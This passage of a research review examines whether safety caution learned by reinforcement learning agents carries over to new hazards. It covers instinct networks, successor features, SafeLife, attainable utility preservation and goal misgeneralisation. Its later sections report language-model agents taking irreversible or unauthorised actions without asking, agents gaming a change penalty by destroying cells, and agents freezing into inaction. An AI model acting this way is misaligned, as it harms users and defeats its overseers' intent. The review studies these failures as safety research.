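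Grbic and Risi first trained a policy on Goal without any hazards, so that it headed for the cylinder regardless of what lay in between. They then froze it, added 24 hazard zones and trained only the instinct, with the reward

r = (1 − h × H) × m × r_t × D

where h is 1 inside a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere, r_t is the agent's progress towards the goal in that step, and H and D are constants. A search gave H = 100 and D = 15 as the best values. For progress of 0.01, a step on safe ground earns 0.15 if the policy has full control (m = 1) and 0.03 if m is 0.2, so the instinct loses reward by interfering needlessly. The same step inside a hazard zone earns −14.85 with m = 1. The instinct therefore does best if it keeps the agent out of the zones and otherwise leaves the policy alone.

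As written, the formula gives a large positive reward when the agent moves away from the goal inside a hazard zone, because r_t and the first bracket are both negative. The frozen policy normally moved towards the goal, so such steps would have been uncommon. Collision counts were low, so there is no sign that the instinct learned to exploit this flaw.

To test transfer, Grbic and Risi combined the trained instinct with an untrained policy, which then learned Buttons or Push. They compared this agent with two that had no instinct. One started from scratch, and the other had a single network that had already trained on Goal. All three received the same reward, which still included a penalty for each step in a hazard zone (1 on Buttons, 10 on Push).

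Over ten runs on Buttons, the agent with the instinct had a median of 608 collisions during training. Each run had 300 rounds of about 215 episodes, so this is roughly one collision per hundred episodes. Both other agents had many more, although earlier training on Goal clearly helped. In the original Safety Gym benchmark, unconstrained methods averaged about 200 collisions per episode on this type of task and constrained methods about 25, but the comparison is rough because Grbic and Risi had modified the environment. The agent with the instinct moved more carefully on Buttons and earned slightly less reward. On Push, where it had to pass through a grid of 20 zones, it avoided hazards almost completely and its median reward was similar to that of the others.

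The agent that had trained on Goal without an instinct had also learned about the hazards, but the results suggest two reasons this was not enough. Learning a new task changed the same weights that stored its caution, and nothing corrected the random actions it tried while learning. Grbic and Risi mention the risk that an agent forgets its caution during retraining, as the Pong agents of Saunders and colleagues did. The instinct could not forget because its weights stayed frozen.

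### Sensors that already identify the hazard

Grbic and Risi state their main assumption that hazard observations are "invariant between all tasks". This is easy to satisfy in Safety Gym. In their experiments, the agent receives a separate ring of 16 distance readings for each kind of object instead of a camera image. Each reading rises from 0 to 1 as an object of that kind comes closer in that direction. One ring responds only to hazards, so the simulator already identifies them, and the instinct only has to learn what to do when that ring's readings rise.

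In the original environment, the goal and the correct button shared a ring, so an agent that had learned to approach the goal could press the correct button without learning anything new. Grbic and Risi gave the two objects separate rings to make the transfer harder, but they left the hazards on a common ring in every task. If they had also given the hazards in Buttons a new ring, the instinct would have had no trained response to it, and there would have been little reason to expect any avoidance.

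The transfer therefore shows that a learned response to a penalty-predicting feature persists when the goal, the hazard layout and the policy that proposes the actions change. It gives no evidence about harm features, because in this simulator a high reading on the hazard ring is practically equivalent to a harmful location.

### Estimates of the distance to harm

Penalties, like filters, can make an agent too timid. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) illustrates this with a small island surrounded by water, where stepping into the water ends the episode with a penalty. A DQN given only the map learned low values for nearly every cell and moved back and forth near its starting point. When its input also included the distance to the nearest water cell, the agent learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and reached the goal.

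The agent is not normally given this distance, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict it. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps until the agent next incurred a cost. The network predicts a probability for each number of steps up to a fixed limit, and the agent receives these probabilities as an additional input. The method doesn't block any actions, so the agent can learn how close to a hazard it is worth going.

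Even without transfer, the extra input raised a standard constrained method's final reward on PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task, from 6.25 to 11.63 and lowered its cost from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps. Mani and colleagues also trained the prediction network on a second task, PointButton1, and reused it on PointGoal1. Even with the network's weights frozen, the agent learned faster and met its cost limit sooner than the standard method did. An agent that trained a new prediction network on PointGoal1 eventually did better, which Mani and colleagues attribute to costly states being distributed differently in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the transferred network matched that final performance and kept the faster early learning.

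This transfer is more demanding than Grbic and Risi's because the frozen network had also learned about dangers that PointGoal1 lacks. In PointButton1, the agent is penalized for pressing a wrong button and has to avoid moving objects as well as fixed hazard zones. PointGoal1 has only the hazard zones, so the transfer went from more kinds of hazard to fewer. Training on PointGoal1 and testing on PointButton1 would have tested novel hazards, because the agent would have faced moving objects for which it had never been penalized.

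Mani and colleagues also acknowledge that their network would rate the start of a long one-way track towards a dangerous place as safe because the harm is many steps away, even though that position is already very risky. The discounted critic has the same weakness.

### Invisible obstacles in new places

An agent can also start a new task without knowing where the hazards are and learn their locations from the costs it incurs. In-context reinforcement learning takes this approach. The network's weights stay fixed after pretraining, but the network receives a record of the new task so far, including past episodes. Its behaviour can improve as the record grows, much as a language model's answers change with its prompt.

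Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added costs to the record, along with a budget that the user sets for each episode. One of their environments is a 9 × 9 grid with a goal and 25 obstacles. The agent perceives only its own position and incurs a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle. Most obstacles and goals were near the centre of the map during pretraining and near the edges at test. A cell's chance of holding an obstacle was proportional to e^(−αd) in pretraining and to e^(αd) at test, where d is its distance from the centre. If α were 0.5, for example, a corner cell would be about ten times less likely to hold an obstacle than a cell next to the centre in pretraining, and about ten times more likely at test.

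The researchers chose this reversal because an ordinary random split can be too easy. If training goals were on the black squares of a chessboard and test goals were on the white ones, every test goal would be new, but an agent could reach it by interpolating between routes it already knew. Moving the obstacles to the edges also penalises an agent that has only memorised that the centre is dangerous.

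Over successive test episodes, the agent's reward rose and its cost fell, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. A larger budget led to bolder exploration and more reward. The results held in two simulated robots with the same kind of invisible obstacles. Two comparison methods that updated their weights during the test did not learn to behave safely. Moeini and colleagues attributed this to the methods not using the record of earlier episodes.

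An agent that cannot see obstacles cannot be relying on their colour or shape, so it must have learned something closer to a procedure, such as not returning to places where it incurred a cost. In principle this would work for any hazard that produces a cost signal, whatever its appearance or mechanism, but the agent has to touch the hazard first. Obstacles cover about 31 per cent of the grid, so an agent that entered ten unknown cells at random would hit about three obstacles. That is tolerable with a budget of up to ten contacts per episode, but the procedure is useless where the first contact is fatal. Moeini and colleagues warn that their method does not remove the risk from hazards missing from the model, and they also recommend human oversight.

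### When a new cost can be evaluated at once

Successor features make it possible to say exactly what an agent can carry over without touching the new hazard. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method for rewards, and Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, extended it to costs. It assumes that the cost of each step is a weighted sum of features:

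cost = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

Here φ lists the features of the step and w their weights. The expected total cost of following a policy is then

Q_cost(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

where ψ, the successor features, is the discounted amount of each feature that the agent can expect to encounter. The agent learns ψ from experience, and ψ does not depend on w. If the weights change, one multiplication and addition per feature gives the new cost of every policy the agent already knows.

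For example, a kitchen robot might track two features, contact with hot surfaces and contact with wet floor, and have learned three routes to the door. Training penalized only heat, so the weights were (1, 0). After a repair leaves some of the robot's wiring exposed, water becomes dangerous too, and the designers change the weights to (1, 1).

| Route | Expected hot contact | Expected wet contact | Cost with weights (1, 0) | Cost with weights (1, 1) |
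|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the hob | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Past the sink | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Over a live cable on dry floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can immediately calculate that the route past the sink now carries a higher penalty than the one past the hob, although wet floor carried no penalty in training. It was already counting its contacts with water and lacked only the weight for them. It could also handle a puddle of hot water, which has features (1, 1), if the harms from heat and water simply added together. The penalty would then be 2 per step.

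No weights w can make the robot avoid the cable, because the cable has the same features as ordinary dry floor, (0, 0), and therefore the same cost. In general, the formula gives any two steps with identical features the same cost. The agent can evaluate a new hazard in advance only if the hazard's cost is a weighted sum of features the agent already tracks.

Barreto and colleagues point out that the formula can represent any reward function, since the reward itself could be one of the features. The later *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) describes the setting as a restricted version of the transfer problem. Both descriptions are correct, because designers can add a feature for any harm they have thought of, but once the features are fixed, the formula can represent only weighted sums of them.

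Someone also has to provide the new weights, or the agent has to estimate them from the costs it observes, which means touching the hazards. With two features and no noise, it needs at least two contacts with different mixtures of heat and water. Everything in the environment except the weights has to stay the same. The wet floor in the example was in the kitchen throughout training, and ψ includes the robot's expected contacts with it. In another kitchen, φ · w would still give the cost of a single step onto wet floor, but the robot would need new estimates of how often each route crosses it.

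The method chooses, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the best stored policy, where ε is the largest error in the value estimates. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4. This guarantee does not ensure a safe route if none of the stored policies contains one.

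Feng and colleagues combine the two kinds of value by choosing the action that maximises reward minus λ times cost. They estimate λ again for each new task, because the λ needed to keep within a safety limit depends on how much reward the task gives for breaking it. In their version of Safety Gym, for instance, one button stood on safe ground and the other inside a trap. From the first task to the second, the reward for pressing the safe button rose from 1 to 2, while the reward for pressing the one in the trap fell from 4 to 1. Feng and colleagues also used a grid of four rooms with 128 successive tasks, and a robot arm with changing target positions. Their method generally had the fewest failures of those they compared, and fixing λ at 0 or 1 led to more failures.

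Their theory allows the cost weights to differ between tasks, and the possible loss grows with the difference. But the experiments changed only the rewards and targets. The traps kept the same positions and cost, so even these experiments didn't test the change described in the kitchen example.

### What a test with new hazards would need

The other methods do not use the formula, but a similar condition applies to them. The Minitaur critic could carry over because the robot's posture and movement predict a fall at either speed, and Grbic and Risi's instinct could because the same ring of sensors responds to hazards in every task. In these experiments, agents largely remain cautious about old hazards when given a new goal, though they perform somewhat worse where the old caution is too strict. None of the experiments introduces a new kind of hazard during the second task.

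Adding a new hazard to Safety Gym would be simple, but the result would depend almost entirely on the sensors. If the new hazard had its own sensor ring, the agent would have no basis for avoiding it. If it shared a ring with the training hazards, the agent couldn't tell it from them and would avoid it without having learned anything about harm. A more informative test would replace the rings with readings of properties such as temperature, speed and weight, train the agent on some harmful combinations and test it on others. The agent would then have to work out which properties made the old hazards harmful, and the test would show whether it had.

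## Side effects that cost no reward in SafeLife

In the lava and robot experiments, the agents had also been penalised during training for every harm that counted at test. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game for studying harm that never changes the agent's reward or cost, so an agent can complete its task and wreck everything around it without being penalised.

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all other cells stay as they are. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate and some spread. Removing a single cell can make a whole pattern collapse.

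The agent moves around the grid and can add or remove life in adjacent squares. In "append" tasks it earns three points for each live cell it creates in a blue goal area, and in "prune" tasks it earns one point for each red cell it removes. It loses these points if its work comes undone. Reaching the exit earns one more point. Green patterns often lie next to the goals or run through them, but they don't affect the score. Wainwright and Eckersley kept them neutral because designers can't list every possible side effect outside a game, even though a penalty for breaking green cells would easily teach the agent to leave them alone.

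A program generates the levels. On still levels, nothing changes unless the agent acts. Dynamic levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. Yellow patterns grow back after a disturbance, but green ones do not. In a third task, navigation, the agent only has to reach the exit and can go through either kind of pattern.

### Measuring the damage

SafeLife measures side effects by comparing the board at the end of play to the board that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. On a still level, the second board is the starting position. Levels with spawners have many possible outcomes, so the program runs both boards for another 1,000 steps and measures how often each square holds each colour.

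The side-effect score is the earth mover's distance between the two averages, which measures how much cells must be moved, created or destroyed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell d squares adds tanh(d/5) to the distance, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Creating or destroying a cell adds 1. The published figures divide this distance by the amount of pattern the agent could have affected. An agent that leaves all green cells alone scores 0 for green damage. For yellow cells, randomness alone gives a score of about 0.1.

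Wainwright and Eckersley intended this measure only for testing. Researchers may train agents with a different penalty, but it must not single out green cells, because training would then target what the test measures.

### Agents trained on score alone

The first agents learned from the game's score using PPO. On 100 still append levels, they earned 48 per cent of the available points and did green damage of 0.35 (standard deviation 0.23). On still prune levels, they earned 76 per cent and did damage of 0.27 (standard deviation 0.18). The navigation agents reached the exit 64 per cent of the time. They did green damage of 0.62, because green patterns are much easier to walk through than yellow ones. An agent also freezes the cells around it, so it can disrupt an oscillating pattern just by walking past.

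Side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training, as the agents began to concentrate on their goals. After that, the agents continued to improve their scores but became no safer.

These agents were penalised for a harm similar to the unpenalised one. If a live cell in a blue goal area died, they lost the three points they had earned for it. Green patterns break by the same rules, so an agent could in principle have learned to be careful with living patterns in general. But green patterns were also present throughout training, so the agents had direct evidence that breaking them did not affect their reward. The fragile tiles in the earlier example ended up with a weight of zero for a similar reason.

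The damage is therefore not evidence that the agents generalised badly. To test whether caution about goal patterns carries over, an experimenter would have to introduce green patterns only at test.

### A penalty for every change

Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a simple penalty, in which the agent lost λ points for each cell that differed from its starting state and regained them if the cell returned to that state. The penalty applied to cells of every colour, except the agent's own cell and its goals. Breaking a green pattern therefore reduced the agent's reward, although nobody had specified it as a harm.

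| Task | λ | Share of points earned | Green damage | Yellow damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, still | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| Append, still | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| Append, still | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | none present |
| Prune, still | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
| Prune, still | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none present |
| Prune, still | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | none present |
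| Prune, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Prune, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Prune, with spawners | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

On still levels, a penalty of λ = 1 reduced green damage by 30 to 40 per cent for a modest loss of points. Larger penalties reduced the damage further, but mainly because the agents did less of everything. On append levels with λ = 1.5, the average episode lasted 980 steps out of a maximum of 1,000.

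With spawners, the penalty caused a new kind of damage. New yellow cells kept appearing, and each counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agent earned points by destroying them. Yellow damage rose from 0.09, about what randomness alone would produce, to 0.91. In the navigation task, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of agents that reached the exit from 64 to 6.7 per cent and did not reduce green damage. The exit leads to another level, where changes in the yellow patterns soon bring more penalties, so the agents may have had little reason to leave.

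### A second agent trained on the damage

One way to avoid repeating this training for every task is to let a separate network learn about the damage. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained two agents with PPO. The task agent learned from the game's score. The safety agent learned from SafeLife's step-by-step side-effect signal and had no other goal. In place of a penalty on its score, the task agent had an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

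total loss = ordinary PPO loss + β × distance between the two agents' action probabilities

The loss therefore penalized the task agent for acting differently from the safety agent, whether or not it had broken anything. One version of the distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 if both agents give every action the same probability and about 0.69 if they never choose the same action. If the task agent steps forward with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1, and these probabilities are reversed for the safety agent, the distance is 0.37. With β = 0.01, this adds 0.0037 to the loss. The other version used an approximation of the Wasserstein distance.

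In the transfer experiments, Miret and colleagues took a safety agent trained on still prune or still append levels, froze it and used it to guide a new task agent. The transfer was zero-shot only for the safety agent, because the task agent still trained on the new task. For the dynamic levels, they used the safety agent from the less similar levels, so the one from still append levels guided pruning and the one from still prune levels guided appending. They compared this setup with a safety agent trained from scratch alongside the task agent and with a baseline that subtracted the side-effect signal directly from the score.

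On still levels, the transferred safety agents worked about as well as those trained from scratch but had little advantage over the baseline. On prune levels, the baseline did slightly less damage but also earned slightly fewer points. On append levels, damage and points were about the same, though the agents guided by the Jensen-Shannon distance finished somewhat faster.

The clearest gain came on dynamic prune levels. The baseline agent barely acted there, so it did very little damage but failed the task. The agents with a safety agent, transferred or not, learned to complete it. A likely reason is that the agent causes all changes on still levels, so a safety agent trained there learns to avoid disturbing things and is never rewarded for wiping out new yellow cells.

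Transfer did not help on dynamic append levels, where agents with a transferred safety agent performed about the same as the baseline on speed, points and damage. Agents whose safety agent had trained on the dynamic levels were faster than both groups and earned slightly more points.

The comparison has no agent trained on score alone, so the success on dynamic prune levels is hard to interpret. In the earlier SafeLife results, score-only agents also did well at pruning with spawners, earning 76 per cent of the points. A transferred safety agent with almost no influence could therefore have produced the same improvement in speed and points. Miret and colleagues used a β of only 0.005 for the transferred agents, half the value for those trained from scratch. They also selected the best version of each task agent using the same 100 test levels on which they reported results, which makes all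 the methods look somewhat better than they would on new levels.

Even if the transfer worked as intended, it was not transfer to an unpenalised harm. The safety agent's entire reward came from the side-effect signal, so it had lost reward for damaging patterns many times before it guided the new task agent. The task agent itself lost no points for the damage. This resembles Grbic and Risi's robot experiment, in which a frozen instinct network kept its learned response to hazard zones while the task changed. In both cases, the place, the task or the dynamics were new, but the harm had already been penalised in training.

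### Penalising lost options

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tries to reduce side effects without any signal about which ones matter. The idea is that destructive actions usually change what an agent could achieve afterwards, even for goals it doesn't have. A robot that breaks a machine in a factory, for instance, can no longer use the machine for anything. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife with the reward

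R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ is the expected return if the agent takes the given action and then pursues auxiliary goal i as well as possible. The formula adds up how much the action changes this return, compared with doing nothing, across the n auxiliary goals.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and there is one auxiliary goal, whose value is 15 if the agent waits and 12 if it removes a red cell in a way that also breaks a green pattern. The penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the agent gets 0.7 instead of 1. If it could remove the cell from another side and leave the value at 15, it would get the full point. The formula uses the absolute difference, so an action that raised the value to 18 would also incur a penalty of 0.3. An agent under this penalty should therefore avoid gaining new abilities as well as losing old ones.

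The penalty should be small for anything the agent can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the best possible return for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.97, this limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, about 8.8 for one that takes ten, and close to 33 for one that takes very long. So pushing a crate aside should bring a small penalty, while breaking a green pattern that the agent cannot easily rebuild may bring a much larger one. The simple penalty ignores how easily a change can be undone, so it penalizes the agent for moving the crate until the agent puts it back.

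The auxiliary goal in the main experiment was almost meaningless. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a variational autoencoder learned to compress the resulting images into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then trained for a million steps to estimate the value of pursuing that reward, before learning the real task with the penalty.

| Levels | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | Agents with the simple penalty |
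|---|---|---|---|
| Append, still, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Prune, still, easy | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Append, still | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Append, with spawners | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP's most impressive result is in the row with spawners, where the simple penalty failed completely and AUP beat ordinary PPO on both measures. On the still levels, AUP earned more reward than the simple penalty but caused no less damage. The agent causes almost every change to a still board, so penalising all changes works well there.

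One auxiliary goal worked well but four or eight worked poorly, although in theory more goals should cover more kinds of loss. Turner and colleagues suggest that breaking patterns lowers the value of most goals at once, so a single goal is often enough to detect the damage. A cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighting of the image's pixels, cut side effects by 48 per cent on the levels with spawners but had little effect elsewhere. Turner and colleagues also suspect that the penalty may accidentally guide the agent towards its task, which could explain why the agent sometimes earned more reward than PPO. If λ was too high, the agent stopped moving, as agents with the simple penalty had tended to do.

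The main comparison tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on. In a separate experiment on the easier append levels, Turner and colleagues varied the number of training levels, up to a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO. This result is better evidence than the main comparison that the agents had learned more than a few safe routes, although the green patterns were still present throughout training.

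### Whether this is transfer of caution

AUP can reasonably be regarded as a replacement for learned caution. During training, the agent lost reward whenever breaking a green pattern changed its auxiliary value, so it learned to avoid green patterns as it would learn from any other penalty. What it learned about one kind of damage did not have to carry over to another, because AUP's penalty formula, which the designers supplied, applies to all kinds of damage.

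A defender of AUP could reply that its designers didn't need to know about green patterns. They tuned the settings on one type of level and used them on three others, and the method reduced damage on all of them. If the purpose of transferring caution is to prevent harms that nobody thought to penalise, a penalty that covers them from the start serves the same purpose. The penalty also relies on generalisation, because its auxiliary values come from a neural network that has to estimate how an unfamiliar action would affect the agent's options.

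This reply works well for damage the agent can do during training, but less well for a hazard that first appears afterwards. The penalty is part of the reward, which no longer changes the agent's behaviour once training ends. When the agent meets a new kind of fragile object, it depends on what its policy network has learned, like any other agent. Designers could keep calculating the penalty during use and block actions that score too high, as a kind of safety filter, but the estimates would have to be accurate for objects the value network had never seen.

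SafeLife could help settle the question. Researchers could train one agent with AUP and another on score alone, using levels where all the fragile patterns are stationary. They could then test both agents, without further training, on levels with oscillating patterns in another colour. If the AUP agent did less damage than the other while earning about as many points, its caution would have transferred. None of the three SafeLife papers reports such a test.

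A penalty on lost options could also miss some harms altogether. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on teaching neural networks to care for others, objects that AUP protects the agent's own options. A household robot that unplugs a neighbour's freezer can still do everything it could do before. Turner and colleagues would probably answer that an auxiliary goal based on observations can register changes that don't matter to the robot's task. That is true in principle, but a goal that reduces the whole scene to one number may not register the pulled plug, and the robot won't see the food spoil.

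Wainwright and Eckersley also point out that when actions are compared with doing nothing, an agent driving a car might count taking its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive choice. AUP makes this comparison at every step, so it gives an agent no reason to prevent harm that its inaction would allow.

### Later experiments on unpenalised harm

A direct test would be to train a reinforcement learning agent to avoid one kind of damage, then measure how much it causes of another kind that never reduced its reward. No one appears to have run this test in 2025 or 2026. Recent work on side effects mostly concerns language models that operate software through tools, and much of it addresses only part of the question.

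*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) confirmed the basic SafeLife result in a more practical setting. It used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents that had to follow rules unrelated to success, such as not repeating a request just after a refusal. Agents rewarded only for the outcome solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. In a benchmark with real shell commands, adding a penalty reduced harmful actions, such as deleting whole directories, from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while the success rate stayed at roughly 10 per cent. As in SafeLife, a penalty could also stop agents from working. When the reward for success was removed and only the penalty remained, every agent's success rate fell to zero. The penalty came from a program that recognised the same harmful commands that were counted in the results, so the reduction does not show whether agents would also avoid harmful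 commands that had not been penalised.

Office assistants also do damage that a test of task success would miss. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scored 11 language models separately on whether they completed a request and whether they changed anything without permission. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests where the model should have asked a question first. In successful runs on unambiguous requests, the rate of unauthorised changes was 4.1 per cent. The study did not train the models, so it cannot show whether caution learned from one harm would transfer to another.

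The experiment closest to a direct test trained a model to imitate correct examples instead of using rewards. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to use office tools and to ask the user before any action it could not reverse, such as deleting an event or sending an email. They then tested it on an online shop, where the irreversible actions were buying, cancelling an order and requesting a refund. None of the shop's tools had appeared in training, and they had different names and dealt with different objects.

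Before training, Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without asking in 498 office tasks. After training it took none. In 547 shop tasks, however, the number of such actions rose from 7 to between 24 and 37, depending on the training data. In two of the three other models that Kovalenko and Redchych trained, it rose more, from 1 to 45 and from 2 to 39. So the training removed the harm it covered but made a similar harm more common. The trained Qwen3-4B was also more ready to use tools in general, which gave it more chances to act without asking. That can't fully explain the rise, because the trained versions paid without asking on 13 to 19 of the 28 purchase tasks, whereas the original model usually asked first.

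Kovalenko and Redchych attribute the failure to the model tying its habit of asking to the names of the office tools, which played the same role as the colour red in the lava experiments. To test a remedy, they added the relevant harm feature, whether a tool's effects were irreversible, to each tool's description and renamed the office tools in a third of the office training examples. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, although the share of purchase tasks completed correctly rose from 32 to 50 per cent. They suspect that two alternative sets of names were too few to break the association.

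## Objects that change colour or shape in simulated games

When tools with similar effects had new names, the office assistants no longer asked first. In a simulated game, researchers can separate features more cleanly, for example by giving a familiar shape a new colour, and see which feature the agent follows. Most experiments of this kind concern goals, and they show how much an agent's choice can depend on details of training that the reward does not specify. Their results apply only partly to hazards, because an agent that avoids an object learns little more about it.

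### A coin that moved and a line that changed colour

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) contains the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent only gets stuck or dies, that is a capability failure instead.

In one version of CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training but in a random place during testing. In the tests, the PPO agents still dodged obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is weak evidence about whether learned avoidance transfers to new hazards, because the obstacles and enemies had not changed.

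Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agents walked through it in all 114 cases, moving away from the states with the highest estimates. A warning based on value estimates, like the one Kenton and colleagues tried, may therefore depend on different features from those that guide the agent's actions.

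One maze experiment tested whether an agent had learned to seek a colour or a shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. Langosco and colleagues report that their results were consistent across several random seeds (the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and its training levels), but they don't say how many seeds they tried.

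In CoinRun, misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers how to make the most of such levels. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets. If an agent loses 1 point on one level in 1,000, its average return falls by only 0.001, so ordinary training does little to correct the mistake. A method that minimises the worst expected regret counts the loss in full, however rare the level is. In procedurally generated gridworlds, agents trained on random levels misgeneralised, while agents trained on levels chosen by regret were more robust, though not perfectly so. Choosing levels by regret might also help agents learn from a rare harmless lookalike, if the level generator can produce one.

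*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy, represented as a readable decision tree, that solved one fixed grid with lava but got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Training on randomised grids fixed this. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck looks more like a failure of capability than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

### One hundred agents that differ only in their seed

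The preference for the yellow gem was less informative than it seemed, because the agent often could not see the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the program shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. Training took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents, usually 100 per experiment. The agents in each experiment differed only in their random seed and faced the same 1,000 test levels.

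The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue, so a network can detect a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and get the same reward. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents still took the gem. When the line was green, many took the line and others took the gem.

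On a plain black background, agents that had to choose between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly. That choice accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour grid. But agents trained on a red line split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, even though a red line shows up in only one grid and should have left them no such choice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this result.

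A hazard test on a handful of agents could also easily miss a rare agent that walks into a hazard. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 behaves this way, a sample of 100 has only an 18 per cent chance of including one.

One result may involve avoidance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for a line steps on an invisible object by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so an agent that ignores the other object should reach its target first in about 80 per cent of trials. Some agents trained on a red line exceeded 80 per cent when the other object was a blue or green line. The researchers suggest that these agents may have perceived the other lines as walls, which would mean they were avoiding harmless objects that had never carried a penalty.

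### When shape matters more than colour

The largest recent follow-up mostly found the opposite preference. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents, each to reach an object with a different combination of one of three colours and one of four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with a new colour or shape, in 100 mazes per pair.

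Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds. Brown and Young fitted a small model to these preferences. If training starts from zero, the model gives a new object the following share of the trained object's value:

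share = (φ′ · Mφ) / (φ · Mφ)

Here φ lists the features of the trained object and φ′ those of the new one. M is a table of how strongly each feature drives learning and how much the network confuses it with the others. For a red cross, the denominator is 4.516 for red, plus 8.882 for the cross, minus 0.828 for the interaction between them. The fitted numbers imply these shares:

| Trained object | New object with the same shape | New object with the same colour |
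|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 63% | Red ring: 25% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 42% | Red ring: 47% |

The formula is a version of the rule in the tile example, where the feature on the larger scale received more of the penalty. Here the network and the image determine the scale. Black had the least influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls were black too.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the second object shared a feature with the first, agents also gave its other feature much less value than they otherwise would have. If the same happens with hazards, an agent that already avoids red may learn little about the heat of a red hotplate, because the colour already predicts the penalty.

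Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, which is a weakness given how much seeds mattered in the earlier mazes. They argue that the many symmetrical combinations of objects serve a similar purpose to multiple seeds. This argument is reasonable for the average effect of a feature, but less so for the behaviour of any one agent.

### Why avoidance is harder to correct

An agent that pursues a goal touches it in every successful episode, whereas the agent that had learned to avoid red would seldom touch a harmless red tile. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses the resulting tendency to underrate an option, known as the hot stove effect.

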